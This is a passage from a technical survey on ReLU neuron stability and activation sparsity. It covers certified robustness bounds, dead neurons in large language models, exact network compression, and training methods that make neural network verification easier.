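To prove that a network's label holds for all changes of size up to, say, 0.5, the method keeps every first-layer neuron whose switching distance is at least 0.5, which is four of the five in the example above. If the reduced matrix has an operator norm of 1.5, the second layer's inputs can move by at most 0.75, so the method keeps the second-layer neurons with distances of at least 0.75. If their reduced matrix has a norm of 0.8, the second layer's outputs can move by at most 0.6.

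A final matrix turns these outputs into class scores. If its norm is 1, each score changes by at most 0.6, and the label is safe if the winning score leads by at least 1.2. The method uses binary search to find the largest input change it can prove safe. Muthukumar and Sulam show that keeping as many neurons as possible at each layer is the best choice for this calculation.

The result is guaranteed but not exact. The product of the norms can greatly overestimate the movement, because the direction that one matrix stretches most is rarely the direction that the next one stretches most. Interval arithmetic also gives loose bounds in deep layers.

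### What the method achieved on digits and house numbers

Muthukumar and Sulam tested their method on classifiers for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and SVHN, a set of house number photographs. Each network had two hidden layers of 500 neurons. They trained the networks for 2,000 steps, with a penalty that pushes the rows of each weight matrix towards being orthogonal. The penalty's strength was 0, 0.001, 0.01 or 0.1.

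For the digit network, at most half of the neurons in each layer were active on any test image, and more neurons switched as the perturbation grew. The bound on how fast the output can change was two to three times tighter with the reduced matrices than with the full ones.

They then measured certified accuracy, the share of validation images for which a method proves that the network's label stays correct under perturbations of a given size. The comparison included FastLip and RecurJac, two other methods that bound how fast a network's output can change. On networks trained without the orthogonality penalty, RecurJac had the highest certified accuracy, and the sparse method did about as well as FastLip. On networks trained with the penalty, the sparse method was the best on MNIST and among the best on SVHN, while the other two became much worse. The sparse method also needed considerably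 less computation.

These tests measured guarantees about the label, not the number of stable neurons or an exact verifier's running time. Another of their experiments, on networks with one hidden layer, is closer to the question of stability. For each image, they found how many neurons they could guarantee would stay inactive under small changes to both the image and the weights. For large enough changes to the image, this number approached zero, and the method had no advantage over one that ignores sparsity.

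Muthukumar and Sulam later measured, in *Sparsity-aware generalization theory for deep neural networks* (2023), how much of a network remains after removing the neurons that are certain to stay inactive when its weights are perturbed. If 60 of a layer's 100 neurons are certain to stay inactive, and so are 50 of the 100 neurons that feed it, then 40 × 50 = 2,000 of its 10,000 weights remain, or 20 percent. On MNIST, this share was smaller in wider networks, so their sparsity was more stable in relative terms. But the perturbations changed the weights rather than the images, and their relative size was only 0.0001 in one of the main comparisons. The difference between narrow and wide networks also shrank as the perturbations grew.

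### Does robustness imply stability?

Several studies have found that sparse networks are more robust, meaning that their outputs change less when the input is perturbed. This doesn't necessarily mean that their neurons are more stable.

The evidence for the first step is decent. *Sparse DNNs with Improved Adversarial Robustness* (2018) reports that sparse networks resisted attacks in both the maximum and the Euclidean norm better than dense ones, until they became so sparse that they lost too much capacity. But the sparsity came from pruning and penalising large weights, so the networks had both sparse weights and sparse activations, and either could explain the result.

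Li, You and colleagues (2023) tested activation sparsity more directly in *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon*. They trained an image classifier that keeps only the 128 largest of each layer's 3,072 activations and sets the rest to zero, so at least 95.8 percent are zero on every input. They compared it with an ordinary version of the same model on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The accuracies under noise are averages over five severity levels.

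| Test images | Ordinary model | Model with 128 activations |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 74.85% | 74.83% |
| Gaussian noise | 39.54% | 42.29% |
| Impulse noise | 37.37% | 40.07% |
| Shot noise | 38.56% | 40.68% |

The sparse model was two to three points more accurate under noise and no worse without it. But random noise is a much weaker test than a search for the worst input in a box. For the neuron with 784 inputs, uniform noise of up to 0.1 per pixel changes the pre-activation by a random amount with a standard deviation of only about 0.08. The pre-activation must rise by 2, or about 25 standard deviations, for the neuron to switch on. Random noise would practically never cause that, but a verifier must still account for the inputs in the box that do.

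The rule that keeps only the 128 largest values also changes what a verifier would have to prove. A neuron with a positive pre-activation outputs zero if 128 others have larger values, so whether it contributes depends on its rank as well as its sign. Fixing every ReLU's phase would not determine which neurons are among the top 128.

The theoretical argument in *A Theoretical Explanation of Activation Sparsity through Flat Minima and Adversarial Robustness* (2023) has a similar gap. It connects sparse activations with resistance to small changes in a network's hidden features. It measures this robustness by the size of the gradient, which describes how fast the loss changes at a given input. An inactive neuron passes on no gradient, whether its pre-activation is −0.01 or −20, so a small gradient doesn't show that the neuron is far from switching on.

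Even if sparse networks were robust in the worst case, the second step would fail, because a robust output does not require stable neurons. In the voting example, at most one of the 100 neurons is active at any point, and its output is at most 0.5. A classifier with the score

$$1 - (a_1 + a_2 + \dots + a_{100})$$

therefore never scores below 0.5 and gives the same answer everywhere in the region. It is robust and at least 99 percent sparse, yet every one of its neurons is unstable.

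Stable neurons don't guarantee a robust output either. If *t* runs from 0 to 1, the neuron max(0, *t* + 1) is always active, but the score max(0, *t* + 1) − 1.5 equals *t* − 0.5 and changes sign at *t* = 0.5. Stability makes the score easy to check, whether or not the output turns out to be robust.

Stable neurons make robustness easier to prove. *Training Certifiably Robust Neural Networks with Efficient Local Lipschitz Bounds* (2021) tightens its bound on how fast the network's output can change by leaving out neurons whose output is constant over the region. Croce and colleagues also observe that many leading methods work well only if most neurons stay either on or off throughout the region.

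Their guarantee shows the difference between the two properties. If the edge of the linear region is closer to *x* than the point where the affine function would change the label, the method proves the label only up to that edge. The network may keep the same label well beyond that edge, even after many neurons have switched.

Real classifiers can also keep the same label throughout the region when many of their ReLUs are unstable. The digit classifier of Xiao and colleagues that averaged 278 unstable ReLUs per image was provably robust on 91.58 percent of test images, even though the bounds could not rule out that those neurons changed phase within the region.

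A network that resists attacks isn't necessarily easy to prove robust either. Adversarial training teaches a network to classify images that an attack has altered, and Croce and colleagues found that the resulting networks often had bounds too loose to prove anything. The classifier for which Xiao and colleagues could prove only 19 percent of images robust was also trained this way. Its average solving time was 2,970 seconds out of the 3,600 allowed, so most of the other images must have timed out, and the network may or may not have been robust on them. Xiao and colleagues raised the proven share to 91.58 percent by adding a penalty on large weights to the same training and removing small weights and some ReLUs. These steps lowered ordinary test accuracy only from 99.17 to 98.94 percent.

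## What samples of inputs show about stability

The exact verifiers described so far work on networks with hundreds or a few thousand neurons, while a large language model can have more than half a million. For models of that size, most of the evidence about which neurons stay inactive comes from running the models on text and recording which activations are zero.

Sampled inputs can prove that a neuron is unstable over a region, but not that it is stable. If the neuron is active on one input in the region and inactive on another, those two inputs prove it unstable. Proving it stable requires ruling out a change of phase on every input in the region. Serra, Kumar and colleagues (2021) base their method on this asymmetry in *Scaling Up Exact Neural Network Compression by ReLU Stability*.

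Even a very large sample can make an unstable neuron look stable. For the neuron with 784 inputs, a trillion random inputs from its box would almost certainly all leave it inactive, although other inputs in the box activate it.

If a neuron outputs zero on *n* inputs drawn independently from some distribution, then with 95 percent confidence it is active on less than about 3/*n* of that distribution. This bound stays above zero however large *n* is.

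### Fewer unused neurons with every token

Mirzadeh and colleagues measured aggregated sparsity, the share of neurons a model has not used after reading the first *t* tokens of a prompt. This share cannot rise as *t* grows. In OPT-6.7B, about 97 percent of neurons output zero on any one token, but only about 50 percent remain unused after 150 tokens of WikiText.

If every neuron were active on a random 3 percent of tokens, far fewer would remain unused:

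$$0.97^{150} \approx 0.01.$$

The researchers made this comparison for two layers over 256 tokens, using each layer's own sparsity. They found more unused neurons than the random model predicts and concluded that the network keeps reusing neurons it has already activated.

Some of that reuse may occur because neurons have different activation rates, whereas the random model gives every neuron in a layer the same rate. The table shows the percentage of unused neurons under three assumptions, all with independent tokens.

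| Tokens read | Every neuron active on 3% of tokens | Half never active, half active on 6% | Half active on 0.01%, half on 6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97 | 97 | 97 |
| 150 | 1 | 50 | 49 |
| 10,000 | 0 | 50 | 18 |
| 1,000,000 | 0 | 50 | 0 |

Both columns on the right fit the figures for OPT-6.7B. In one, half of the neurons could be stably inactive, while in the other every neuron is eventually active, and 150 tokens are not enough to distinguish the two cases.

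The measurement does prove that many neurons are unstable. Only about 3 percent of neurons are active on an average token, so at most about 3 percent can be active on all 150. At least 47 percent were therefore active on one token and inactive on another. If we treat each feed-forward block as a separate network, these neurons are unstable over any region that contains the 150 vectors their block received.

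That region is much larger than the boxes verifiers normally use. In a proof about small changes to one fixed sentence, each token position also has its own copy of every neuron, so a neuron that is active at the fifth token and inactive at the ninth could be stable at both.

Mirzadeh and colleagues also tested whether the set of used neurons is nearly complete after a while. The model read 128 tokens and then generated more, but for alternate stretches of tokens it could use only the down-projection rows it had already loaded. Perplexity rose slightly, whereas it rose notably when they chose the rows at random. The neurons already used were thus a good substitute for the ones new tokens would activate, but new tokens must still have activated some others.

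### Union sparsity in batches

When a server generates text for several users at once, the relevant figure is union sparsity, the share of neurons that output zero on every input in the batch.

In Deja Vu, Liu and colleagues found that the number of neurons their system selected grew more slowly than the batch size. They take this as a sign that a few neurons are active on many inputs while most are active on few. Slow growth alone is weak evidence for that, because random activation also produces it. If each input activated a random 3 percent of neurons, 32 independent inputs would together activate about 62 percent, rather than the 96 percent that proportional growth would give. The layer-by-layer comparison in OPT-6.7B is more informative because it includes a random baseline.

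*Polar Sparsity* (Shrestha, Settlemyer et al., 2025) measured union sparsity layer by layer on WikiText-2. In OPT-66B, most neurons in the early layers stayed inactive even across large batches, since a single token activates less than 1 percent of them. Union sparsity fell faster with batch size in deeper layers. The other OPT models showed the same pattern.

In relufied Llama-2-7B, by contrast, many neurons were zero on single inputs, but the number that were zero on every input in a batch fell quickly as the batch grew. No group of layers stood out. A version converted with another method, ProSparse, had sparser deep layers but showed much the same decline. Shrestha and colleagues suggest that the OPT models developed steadier patterns because they used ReLU throughout their long training, whereas the Llama versions were only briefly trained further after conversion.

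Much of the difference probably arises simply because fewer of Llama's neurons are inactive on each input. If neurons activated at random in both models, eight independent inputs would leave only 4 percent of neurons unused at the 67 percent sparsity that Song and colleagues measured in a relufied Llama-2-7B, compared with 78 percent at the 97 percent sparsity of OPT-6.7B.

### Dead neurons in OPT

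Neurons that stay inactive over a very large sample are the best candidates for stable inactivity. Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, looked for such neurons in OPT models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. They ran the models on more than 20 million tokens from sources including Wikipedia, Reddit, program code, mathematics problems, court opinions and medical abstracts, and called a neuron dead if it was never active.

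In some layers in the first half of OPT-66B, over 70 percent of neurons were dead, and the second half had practically no dead neurons. Larger models had more dead neurons.

Shrestha and colleagues came to the opposite conclusion about early OPT layers. They simulated a batch of 10,000 WikiText-2 samples and report that the initial layers "approach dense", so the neurons that were unused in smaller batches were not dead.

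Both studies count a neuron as active when its ReLU output is above zero, so a difference in definition doesn't explain the conflict. The amount of text doesn't explain it either. If the 10,000 samples were single tokens, a neuron active on one of them would typically be active thousands of times in 20 million tokens. If they were passages of 2,000 tokens each, the two studies used about the same amount of text, but Voita and colleagues drew theirs from more varied sources. The two results are unlikely to both be right for the same layers of the same model.

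The findings may concern different models or layers. Shrestha and colleagues don't give the model's size for this test, and smaller OPT models have fewer dead neurons. The "initial layers" may not be those where Voita and colleagues found the most dead neurons. The findings may also differ because of the marker that opens a text, which accounts for most of the activations of many neurons. A study that counts it would find fewer dead neurons than one that leaves it out.

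For OPT-66B, the result from Voita and colleagues deserves more weight than the "approach dense" claim, because they name the model, give a percentage and describe the data. "Approach dense" could mean 80 percent or 99 percent.

A neuron that is inactive on 20 million tokens may still be active on other inputs. Voita and colleagues leave open whether the dead neurons are permanently inactive or respond to something too rare to appear in their data. Their other findings make the second explanation plausible for at least some of these neurons. OPT-66B has 5,351 neurons that each detect a handful of tokens, usually variants of one word. One is active almost only on "weather" and "Weather", so it would probably look dead in texts that don't contain the word. Other neurons are active only at the first few positions of a text, whatever the words are, and would look dead in a sample taken from the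 middle of documents.

The layers with the most dead neurons are also those where the remaining neurons activate least often. One would expect this if many of the dead neurons do activate, but even more rarely.

### Dead neurons under other definitions

*Aurora* (Dewulf, Pai and colleagues, 2026) reports far fewer dead neurons in Rnj-1, a language model with 8.3 billion parameters. About 5,630 of its 524,288 feed-forward neurons (1.1 percent) were dead. Most were in the early layers, and beyond the tenth layer the share of dead neurons stayed below 0.1 percent.

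This figure isn't comparable with the 70 percent in OPT-66B. Rnj-1 has gated blocks with GELU, which rarely outputs exactly zero, so almost no neurons would count as never active. Dewulf and colleagues instead call a neuron dead if its activations are below 5 percent of the layer's median size and its weights play almost no part in the updates that further training would make. In later layers, they found neurons that met the second condition but still had large activations, so a weak training signal doesn't prove that a neuron is inactive.

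They tested the model on four collections of text: two from the web, one of program code and one of mathematics. Of the neurons that were dead on one collection, 99.8 to 99.9 percent were dead on all four. These neurons are therefore unlikely to respond to only one of these kinds of text, though they could still respond to something that none of the collections contains.

Dewulf and colleagues trace the problem to Muon, the optimiser used to train Rnj-1. Muon can give very small updates to a neuron with small gradients, which then learns too slowly to recover. In their own training runs, making the updates equally large for all neurons in a layer prevented this. Laguna-XS.2, another model trained with Muon, had about 28 percent dead neurons in its first layer. Dewulf and colleagues describe their results for both public models as preliminary. Some dead neurons may be failures of training,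 while others may respond only to rare patterns, as Voita and colleagues suspect for OPT. A neuron can still change phase somewhere in a region even if a training failure has left it with almost no influence.

Models trained with an L1 penalty on their activations have even more zeros, but their neurons don't become permanently inactive. In Cetin and colleagues' 1.5-billion-parameter model, the strongest penalty they tried left an average of less than one active neuron per layer. A small fraction of tokens still activated several hundred neurons. If a region of layer inputs contains both one of these tokens and an average token, nearly all the neurons that the first token activates are unstable over that region.

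The milder penalty that Cetin and colleagues recommend leaves just under 30 of a layer's 5,632 neurons active on average. If a random 30 were active on each token, 45 percent would still be unused after 150 tokens and about 0.5 percent after 1,000. Higher sparsity delays when a model has used all its neurons, but doesn't determine whether it ever does. They mention early results in which countering dead neurons improved very sparse models, so the penalty probably produces some dead neurons as well.

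### From unobserved phases to a proof

Serra, Kumar and colleagues use a sample of inputs to find neurons that may be stable, then test those neurons with a mixed-integer program. Their region is the set of all valid inputs, which for a digit classifier means every image whose 784 pixels lie between 0 and 1, including images of random noise.

They start by running the training set through the network, which takes a few seconds on a GPU. Neurons seen in both phases are unstable and need no further work. Let *C*<sub>0</sub> be the neurons seen only inactive and *C*<sub>1</sub> those seen only active. With a binary variable *q*<sub>i</sub> for each neuron's phase, as in the standard encoding, the program looks for a valid input that maximises

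$$\sum_{i \in C_0} q_i + \sum_{i \in C_1} (1 - q_i).$$

This sum is the number of neurons that the input puts into a phase not yet observed for them. If it is positive, those neurons are unstable, and the program removes them from the two sets and searches again. Once the maximum sum is zero, every neuron left in *C*<sub>0</sub> is stably inactive and every neuron left in *C*<sub>1</sub> is stably active.

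Suppose a network has one input *t* between 0 and 1 and four neurons, with the pre-activations *t* − 0.5, *t* − 0.95, *t* − 2 and *t* + 1. In a sample of *t* = 0.2, 0.7 and 0.9, *t* − 0.5 appears in both phases, *t* − 0.95 and *t* − 2 are always inactive, and *t* + 1 is always active. The program then finds *t* = 1, which activates *t* − 0.95. The next search finds no input that switches either of the remaining two neurons, which proves that *t* − 2 is stably inactive and *t* + 1 is stably active. Deleting both neurons that were inactive on all three samples would have changed the network's output for *t* above 0.95.

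For a network with *N* neurons, the search takes at most *N* + 1 rounds. There are 2*N* phases to observe, any single input shows *N* of them, and each later round either adds at least one or ends the search. In each round, the solver can stop at any input that shows a new phase, without finding the best one. Only the last round requires a complete search, because the solver must prove that no such input exists.

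Serra and colleagues do all of this within one run of the solver. They also run the network on inputs the solver finds while ignoring the whole-number restriction, to see which neurons activate. Earlier methods solved separate programs for individual neurons. The new method was a median of 83 times faster than the best of these on MNIST and 183 times faster on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. The pass over the training set alone accounted for a median factor of 3.2 on MNIST.

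Once the researchers know which neurons are stable, they delete the inactive ones and merge the active ones, much as Zhong and colleagues do. The smaller network computes the same function on every valid input and needs no retraining. The method handled networks with five hidden layers of 100 neurons and with two layers of 800 within minutes. It removed about 20 percent of the neurons and 40 percent of the connections from MNIST classifiers, and up to 56 percent of the connections from CIFAR-10 classifiers. The share of connections is higher because removing a neuron at either end of a connection removes the connection. If two neighbouring layers each lose a fifth of their neurons, 36 percent of the connections between them disappear.

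Unlike ordinary classifiers, these were trained with an L1 penalty on the weights that was weak enough not to reduce accuracy. The penalty of Cetin and colleagues applies to activations instead.

A neuron that is stable over a region is also stable over any smaller region inside it, so a proof of stability over all valid images can be reused in every later robustness check on the same network. At least 20 percent of the neurons are therefore stable over any smaller box of valid images.

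The same program can't determine whether the dead neurons of OPT-66B are permanently inactive, because attention and normalisation are not piecewise linear. Examining each neuron alone isn't enough either. As Serra and colleagues note, any neuron with a nonzero weight has some input vector that activates it, so the answer depends on which vectors the earlier layers can produce.

Normalisation does give one usable limit. Before the feed-forward block, it rescales the token's vector to a length of at most √*d*, where *d* is the number of coordinates, then multiplies each coordinate by a fixed gain and adds a fixed offset. With *g* for the gains, *c* for the offsets, and *w* and *b* for the neuron's weights and bias, the pre-activation is at most

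$$\sqrt{d}\,\|g \odot w\|_2 + w \cdot c + b.$$

If this number is zero or less, the neuron outputs zero on every possible text. The test takes almost no computation, but it also covers many vectors that no text produces, so it could miss most of the permanently inactive neurons.

### From one region to the next

A verifier that checks thousands of regions around the same image could save time by reusing its results. Das and colleagues study one way to do this. After proving a property for one region, the verifier stores a template, which is a box of neuron outputs at some layer for which the rest of the network always gives the right answer. If the outputs for another region fit inside that box, the proof covers that region too.

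A template that covers many regions has to allow for every neuron that is unstable in any of them. To measure how many that is, Das and colleagues count jointly stable neurons. For *m* regions and a layer of *n* neurons, the measure at level *p* is

$$J_p = \frac{\#\{\text{neurons provably stable in at least } p \cdot m \text{ regions}\}}{n}.$$

At *p* = 1, *J*<sub>1</sub> counts only the neurons that are stable in every region. Suppose a layer has 200 neurons and a verifier checks 1,000 regions, with exactly one unstable neuron in each. If the same neuron is unstable every time, *J*<sub>1</sub> is 99.5 percent. If each neuron is unstable in five regions, *J*<sub>1</sub> is zero, although every neuron is stable in 99.5 percent of the regions.

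Das and colleagues ran tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10, using 100 images for each network. The networks were trained with six methods: ordinary training, adversarial training and four methods that aim at provable robustness. Some input regions allowed up to 30 scattered pixels to change, and others allowed changes to a patch of two by two pixels. The MNIST tests also included small rotations combined with changes in contrast and brightness.

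As already described, *J*<sub>p</sub> usually fell steeply in the first layer and more gently in later layers, and this held for all three kinds of region. Templates covered very few regions in the first layer but more in later layers, where largely the same neurons were unstable from region to region. A gentle fall doesn't mean that most neurons are stable, since *J*<sub>p</sub> would not fall at all in a layer where the same half of the neurons was unstable in every region.

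Joint stability was not always enough for reuse. In the early layers of two CIFAR-10 networks, one trained normally and one adversarially, many neurons were stable across regions, but few regions fitted the template. A neuron can stay active in two regions and still have outputs between 1 and 2 in one and between 3 and 4 in the other.

Results for 1,000 regions are much stronger evidence than results for 1,000 inputs, because each one covers every input in its region. But the regions are still a sample: there are about 10<sup>54</sup> ways to choose 30 pixels from a digit image, and a neuron that is stable for 1,000 of these choices may be unstable for another. All the regions in each comparison also came from one image, so the measure doesn't show whether a neuron that is stable around that image is stable around others.

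FastCert, the researchers' own verification tool, samples regions only to plan its work. It tries templates on 200 regions per image, estimates how many of the other regions they would cover, and chooses the layers where reusing templates should save time. On average, it ran 1.13 times as fast as an earlier method with fixed layers. Where templates were useless, FastCert lost 1.6 percent of the time to the trial, while the earlier method lost 10.1 percent. A misleading sample makes FastCert slower but cannot produce a false proof, because any region that doesn't fit a template still goes through the full computation.

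## Training for zeros and training for stable neurons

Training can give a network more zeros by penalizing each neuron's output on the training inputs. It can also give the network more stable neurons, using a penalty on instability that depends on bounds on each neuron's pre-activation over the whole region around each training input.

### Two penalties on the same neuron

Suppose a neuron's pre-activation is −0.1 on some training input and ranges over [−1, 0.8] in the region around that input. The neuron outputs zero on the input but is unstable over the region.

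The L1 penalty that Cetin and colleagues use is proportional to the size of a neuron's output. Here the output is zero and stays zero if the pre-activation moves slightly, so the penalty has no gradient. The same is true at −20. The prediction loss gives the neuron no gradient on this input either. Cetin and colleagues therefore compute gradients only for the non-zero activations during training, and their 2-billion-parameter model trained 21.9 percent faster.

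A neuron's pre-activation on an input where it is inactive can still change, because the neuron has the same weights on every input. If the neuron is active on a similar input, lowering its output there will probably lower its pre-activation on the inactive input too. Once the neuron is inactive on every training input, this indirect effect also stops, even if its pre-activations are very close to zero.

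Xiao and colleagues designed a loss for stability instead. With *l* and *u* for the bounds on a neuron's pre-activation, the product sign(*l*) · sign(*u*) is 1 for a stable neuron and −1 for an unstable one, but it is flat almost everywhere and so gives no useful gradient. They replaced it with a smooth function,

$$-\tanh(1 + lu),$$

summed over the neurons and added to the training loss with an adjustable weight. For the example neuron, *lu* = −0.8 and the loss is −tanh(0.2), or about −0.20.

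If the pre-activation *z* lies in the middle of a range with half-width *r*, then

$$lu = (z - r)(z + r) = z^2 - r^2.$$

The table shows both penalties for a half-width of 0.9.

| Pre-activation | Range | Output (L1 penalty) | Stability loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.9 | [−1.8, 0] | 0 | −0.76 |
| −0.1 | [−1, 0.8] | 0 | −0.20 |
| 0 | [−0.9, 0.9] | 0 | −0.19 |
| 0.1 | [−0.8, 1] | 0.1 | −0.20 |
| 0.9 | [0, 1.8] | 0.9 | −0.76 |

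The stability loss is the same for a neuron that is always active as for one that is always inactive. It is highest at a pre-activation of zero, which is where the L1 penalty stops lowering an active neuron's pre-activation. The L1 penalty could even make the stably active neuron in the last row unstable.

Narrowing the range also lowers the stability loss. For the example neuron, shrinking the half-width lowers the loss nine times as fast as moving the midpoint. With a half-width of 0.1, the range would be [−0.2, 0], and the neuron would be stable with the same pre-activation on the training input. In the first layer, the half-width is ε‖*w*‖<sub>1</sub>, so smaller weights narrow the range.

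A low stability loss doesn't prove that a neuron is stable, so the way to check the result of training is to count the neurons that are still unstable. Dividing the example neuron's weights and bias by ten shrinks its range to [−0.1, 0.08]. The neuron still switches at the same inputs, but its loss drops to −0.76, almost the same as for a neuron that is only just stable. The loss is also nearly flat for very wide ranges. At [−3, 3], its slope with respect to *lu* is less than one millionth, so training hardly affects such a neuron.

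### Moving the threshold

Mirzadeh and colleagues tried a shifted ReLU on Llama that produces more zeros by raising the threshold from 0 to 1. A neuron is then unstable if its pre-activation range over the input region extends to both sides of 1.

Raising the threshold can make a neuron stable or unstable. A neuron with the range [−3, 0.8] is unstable with a threshold of 0 and stably inactive with a threshold of 1. With the same change, a neuron with the range [0.5, 2] goes from stably active to unstable. Both neurons output zero on at least as many inputs as before.

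Whether the shift helps overall depends on whether more ranges contain 0 or 1. For Llama, more probably contain 0. About 62 percent of its gate pre-activations are below 0 and, by the researchers' estimate, 95 percent are below 1. A normal distribution with these two shares has a mean of −0.23 and a standard deviation of 0.75. If every pre-activation could vary by up to 0.2 in either direction over a region, about 20 percent of the ranges would contain 0 and about 6 percent would contain 1. This estimate is rough because real ranges differ in width and further training could change them.

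Bias shaping, a method by Xu, Mozumder and colleagues (2024), changes the biases of unstable neurons during training to stabilise them, according to *Training Verification-Friendly Neural Networks via Neuron Behavior Consistency* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024). For the range [−1, 0.8], lowering the bias by 0.8 would make the neuron stably inactive, and raising it by 1 would make it stably active. But a neuron uses the same bias for every image, so a shift that stabilises it around one image can destabilise it around another.

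### Adding one technique at a time

Xiao and colleagues tested their stability loss on a small digit classifier with two convolutional layers and a layer of 100 neurons, about 4,800 ReLUs in total. They started from adversarial training and added other techniques one by one before adding the stability loss. They ran an exact verifier on the 10,000 test images, with a limit of 120 seconds per image. The first network took so long to verify that they raised the limit to an hour and tried only 100 images. The results are for ε = 0.1.

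| Training | Test accuracy | Unstable ReLUs per image | Average solving time | Images proved robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 99.17% | 1,518 | 2,970 s | 19.00% |
| + L1 penalty on weights | 99.00% | 505 | 22.0 s | 82.17% |
| + removal of small weights | 98.99% | 503 | 11.7 s | 89.13% |
| + removal of some ReLUs | 98.94% | 278 | 6.4 s | 91.58% |
| + stability loss | 98.68% | 101 | 0.5 s | 94.33% |

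The largest gain came from the L1 penalty on weights. Xiao and colleagues attribute it to weight sparsity, which leaves the solver with fewer variables. But the penalty also removed two thirds of the unstable ReLUs, as expected, since it narrows the neurons' ranges. This step therefore doesn't show how much of the gain came from weight sparsity and how much from having fewer unstable ReLUs.

The next step was to set all weights smaller than 0.001 to zero. This left the number of unstable ReLUs almost unchanged, but it halved the solving time and cut the time to build the mixed-integer program from 79 to 19 seconds. Weight sparsity therefore speeds up an exact verifier even when it doesn't stabilise any neurons.

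The stability loss made verification another 13 times faster. The speedup was smaller on larger boxes, at 8 times for ε = 0.2 and 4 times for ε = 0.3. In all three cases, the stability loss lowered test accuracy by less than half a percentage point and raised the share of images proved robust by about three points.

A heavier weight on the loss had a larger effect. At about four times the weight used in the table, the network had 16 percent as many unstable ReLUs as one trained without the loss, the verifier was 65 times faster, and test accuracy was 1.00 point lower. The two networks differed only in this weight, so the comparison is good evidence that training for stability speeds up exact verification.

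The loss worked less well on the colour photographs of CIFAR-10:

| | ε = 2/255, without loss | ε = 2/255, with loss | ε = 8/255, without loss | ε = 8/255, with loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test accuracy | 64.64% | 61.12% | 50.69% | 40.45% |
| Unstable ReLUs per image | 360 | 234 | 666 | 54 |
| Average solving time | 21.8 s | 13.5 s | 82.9 s | 22.3 s |
| Images proved robust | 45.53% | 45.93% | 7.09% | 20.27% |

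For the larger box, the share of images proved robust almost tripled, but the network may have become less robust. Without the stability loss, the verifier proved 7.09 percent of the images robust and ran out of time on many others, while attacks showed that at most 31.28 percent could be robust. The true share was therefore between those two figures. With the loss, it was between 20.27 and 22.74 percent. The loss made robustness much easier to determine but lowered test accuracy by ten points. Xiao and colleagues suggest that a robust CIFAR-10 classifier may need more unstable ReLUs than a digit classifier does.

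### Removing neurons that are rarely active

The "removal of some ReLUs" in the first table is based on counts from the training set. If fewer than 10 percent of the training images activate a ReLU, Xiao and colleagues replace it with zero. If fewer than 10 percent leave it inactive, they replace it with the identity function, which passes on the pre-activation unchanged. After either change, the unit needs no binary variable in any input region.

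Pruning a neuron because it is rarely active on samples enforces stability by changing the network. The original neuron may be active on 9 percent of the training images, and the pruned network loses all of those activations. A proof about the pruned network therefore doesn't apply to the original. Serra and colleagues avoid this problem by proving that a neuron is stable before they delete it.

Duong and colleagues object that earlier methods for increasing stability don't verify the original network. This is a serious problem if the original is already in use. If its owner deploys the modified version instead, the proof applies to the deployed network, which then only has to be accurate enough. In Xiao and colleagues' digit classifier, removing the ReLUs lowered test accuracy by only 0.05 points.

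The same rule would ruin a network whose neurons are each active on only a few inputs. With ten address inputs, the lookup network of Awasthi and colleagues has 1,024 neurons, each active on about one in 2,000 random inputs, and the rule would replace all of them with zero. In OPT-6.7B, neurons are active on about 3 percent of tokens on average, so at most 30 percent of them can be active on a tenth of the tokens or more. The rule would delete at least 70 percent of the neurons, including any that respond to a single word.

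### Replacing ReLUs with straight lines

A neuron that outputs zero everywhere is easy to verify because it is linear, and the same is true of a neuron that computes any other linear function. *Linearity Grafting* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) therefore replaces selected ReLUs with *az* + *b*, where *z* is the pre-activation and training determines *a* and *b* separately for each neuron.

They start with an adversarially trained network and rank its neurons both by the number of images around which each is unstable and by its importance to the network's output, which they estimate from gradients. They then replace neurons that are often unstable but not very important, and train the network further. The table shows the effects of replacing half the neurons in a seven-layer classifier and of activation pruning, which removes the half with the smallest activations.

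| Data | Network | Unstable neurons | Images proved robust | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, ε = 0.1 | original | 31.27% | 0.10% | 99.29% |
| | activation pruning | 7.38% | 4.20% | 99.22% |
| | grafting | 5.85% | 82.30% | 98.68% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255 | original | 17.75% | 1.30% | 84.90% |
| | activation pruning | 5.54% | 25.80% | 65.08% |
| | grafting | 4.32% | 39.12% | 62.23% |

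Grafting hardly affected accuracy on the digits but lowered it by more than 22 points on CIFAR-10. Pruning left the digit classifier with nearly as few unstable neurons as grafting did, but the verifier could prove far fewer images robust. The share of unstable neurons therefore doesn't reliably predict verification time when two networks differ in other ways.

The choice of which neurons to replace seems to matter more than whether they are replaced with zero or a learned line. On a smaller CIFAR-10 network, Chen and colleagues selected neurons by both importance and instability. They could prove 48.4 percent of images robust when they replaced these neurons with zero, compared with 50.4 percent when they used learned lines. In the seven-layer CIFAR-10 classifier, they could prove only 2.1 percent of images robust after replacing the least important half of the neurons, compared with 38.7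 percent after replacing the most unstable half.

Chen and colleagues call sparsity "only a special case of linearity". Grafting can make neurons stable without making their outputs zero. The learned slopes are mostly between 0.1 and 0.3, so a grafted neuron outputs exactly zero only when *az* + *b* is zero. With half the neurons grafted, activation sparsity can hardly exceed 50 percent, yet none of the grafted neurons needs a binary variable.

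### Weights of the same sign

Some neurons are stable but have bounds too loose to prove it. In *T4V*, Lin, Ivanov and colleagues try to tighten those bounds by training the weights in each layer to have the same sign.

Interval arithmetic is exact if all weights are positive. Every neuron then rises with every input, so all neurons reach their lowest values at the lowest corner of the box and their highest values at the highest corner. When weights have mixed signs, the bounds can be loose, as they were for the neurons with pre-activations *t* + 2 and 2 − *t*.

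Lin and colleagues use a square that turns by 45 degrees at every step to illustrate how this error grows. Interval arithmetic encloses the turned square in an upright box, then turns that box at the next step and encloses it again. Each step makes the box √2 times wider. After eight steps the true square is back where it started, but the computed box is 16 times as wide as the square.

A network with only positive weights can't compute a function that falls when an input rises, so Lin and colleagues penalize negative weights rather than forbid them. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, a moderate penalty made verification significantly easier and slightly reduced accuracy and robustness. With a heavy penalty, the losses outweighed the gains.

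This method makes more neurons provably stable, but it may reduce the number of zeros. If a neuron's inputs and weights are all non-negative, its pre-activation is at least its bias, so it can output zero on some inputs and a positive number on others only if its bias is negative.

### Comparing phases at two inputs

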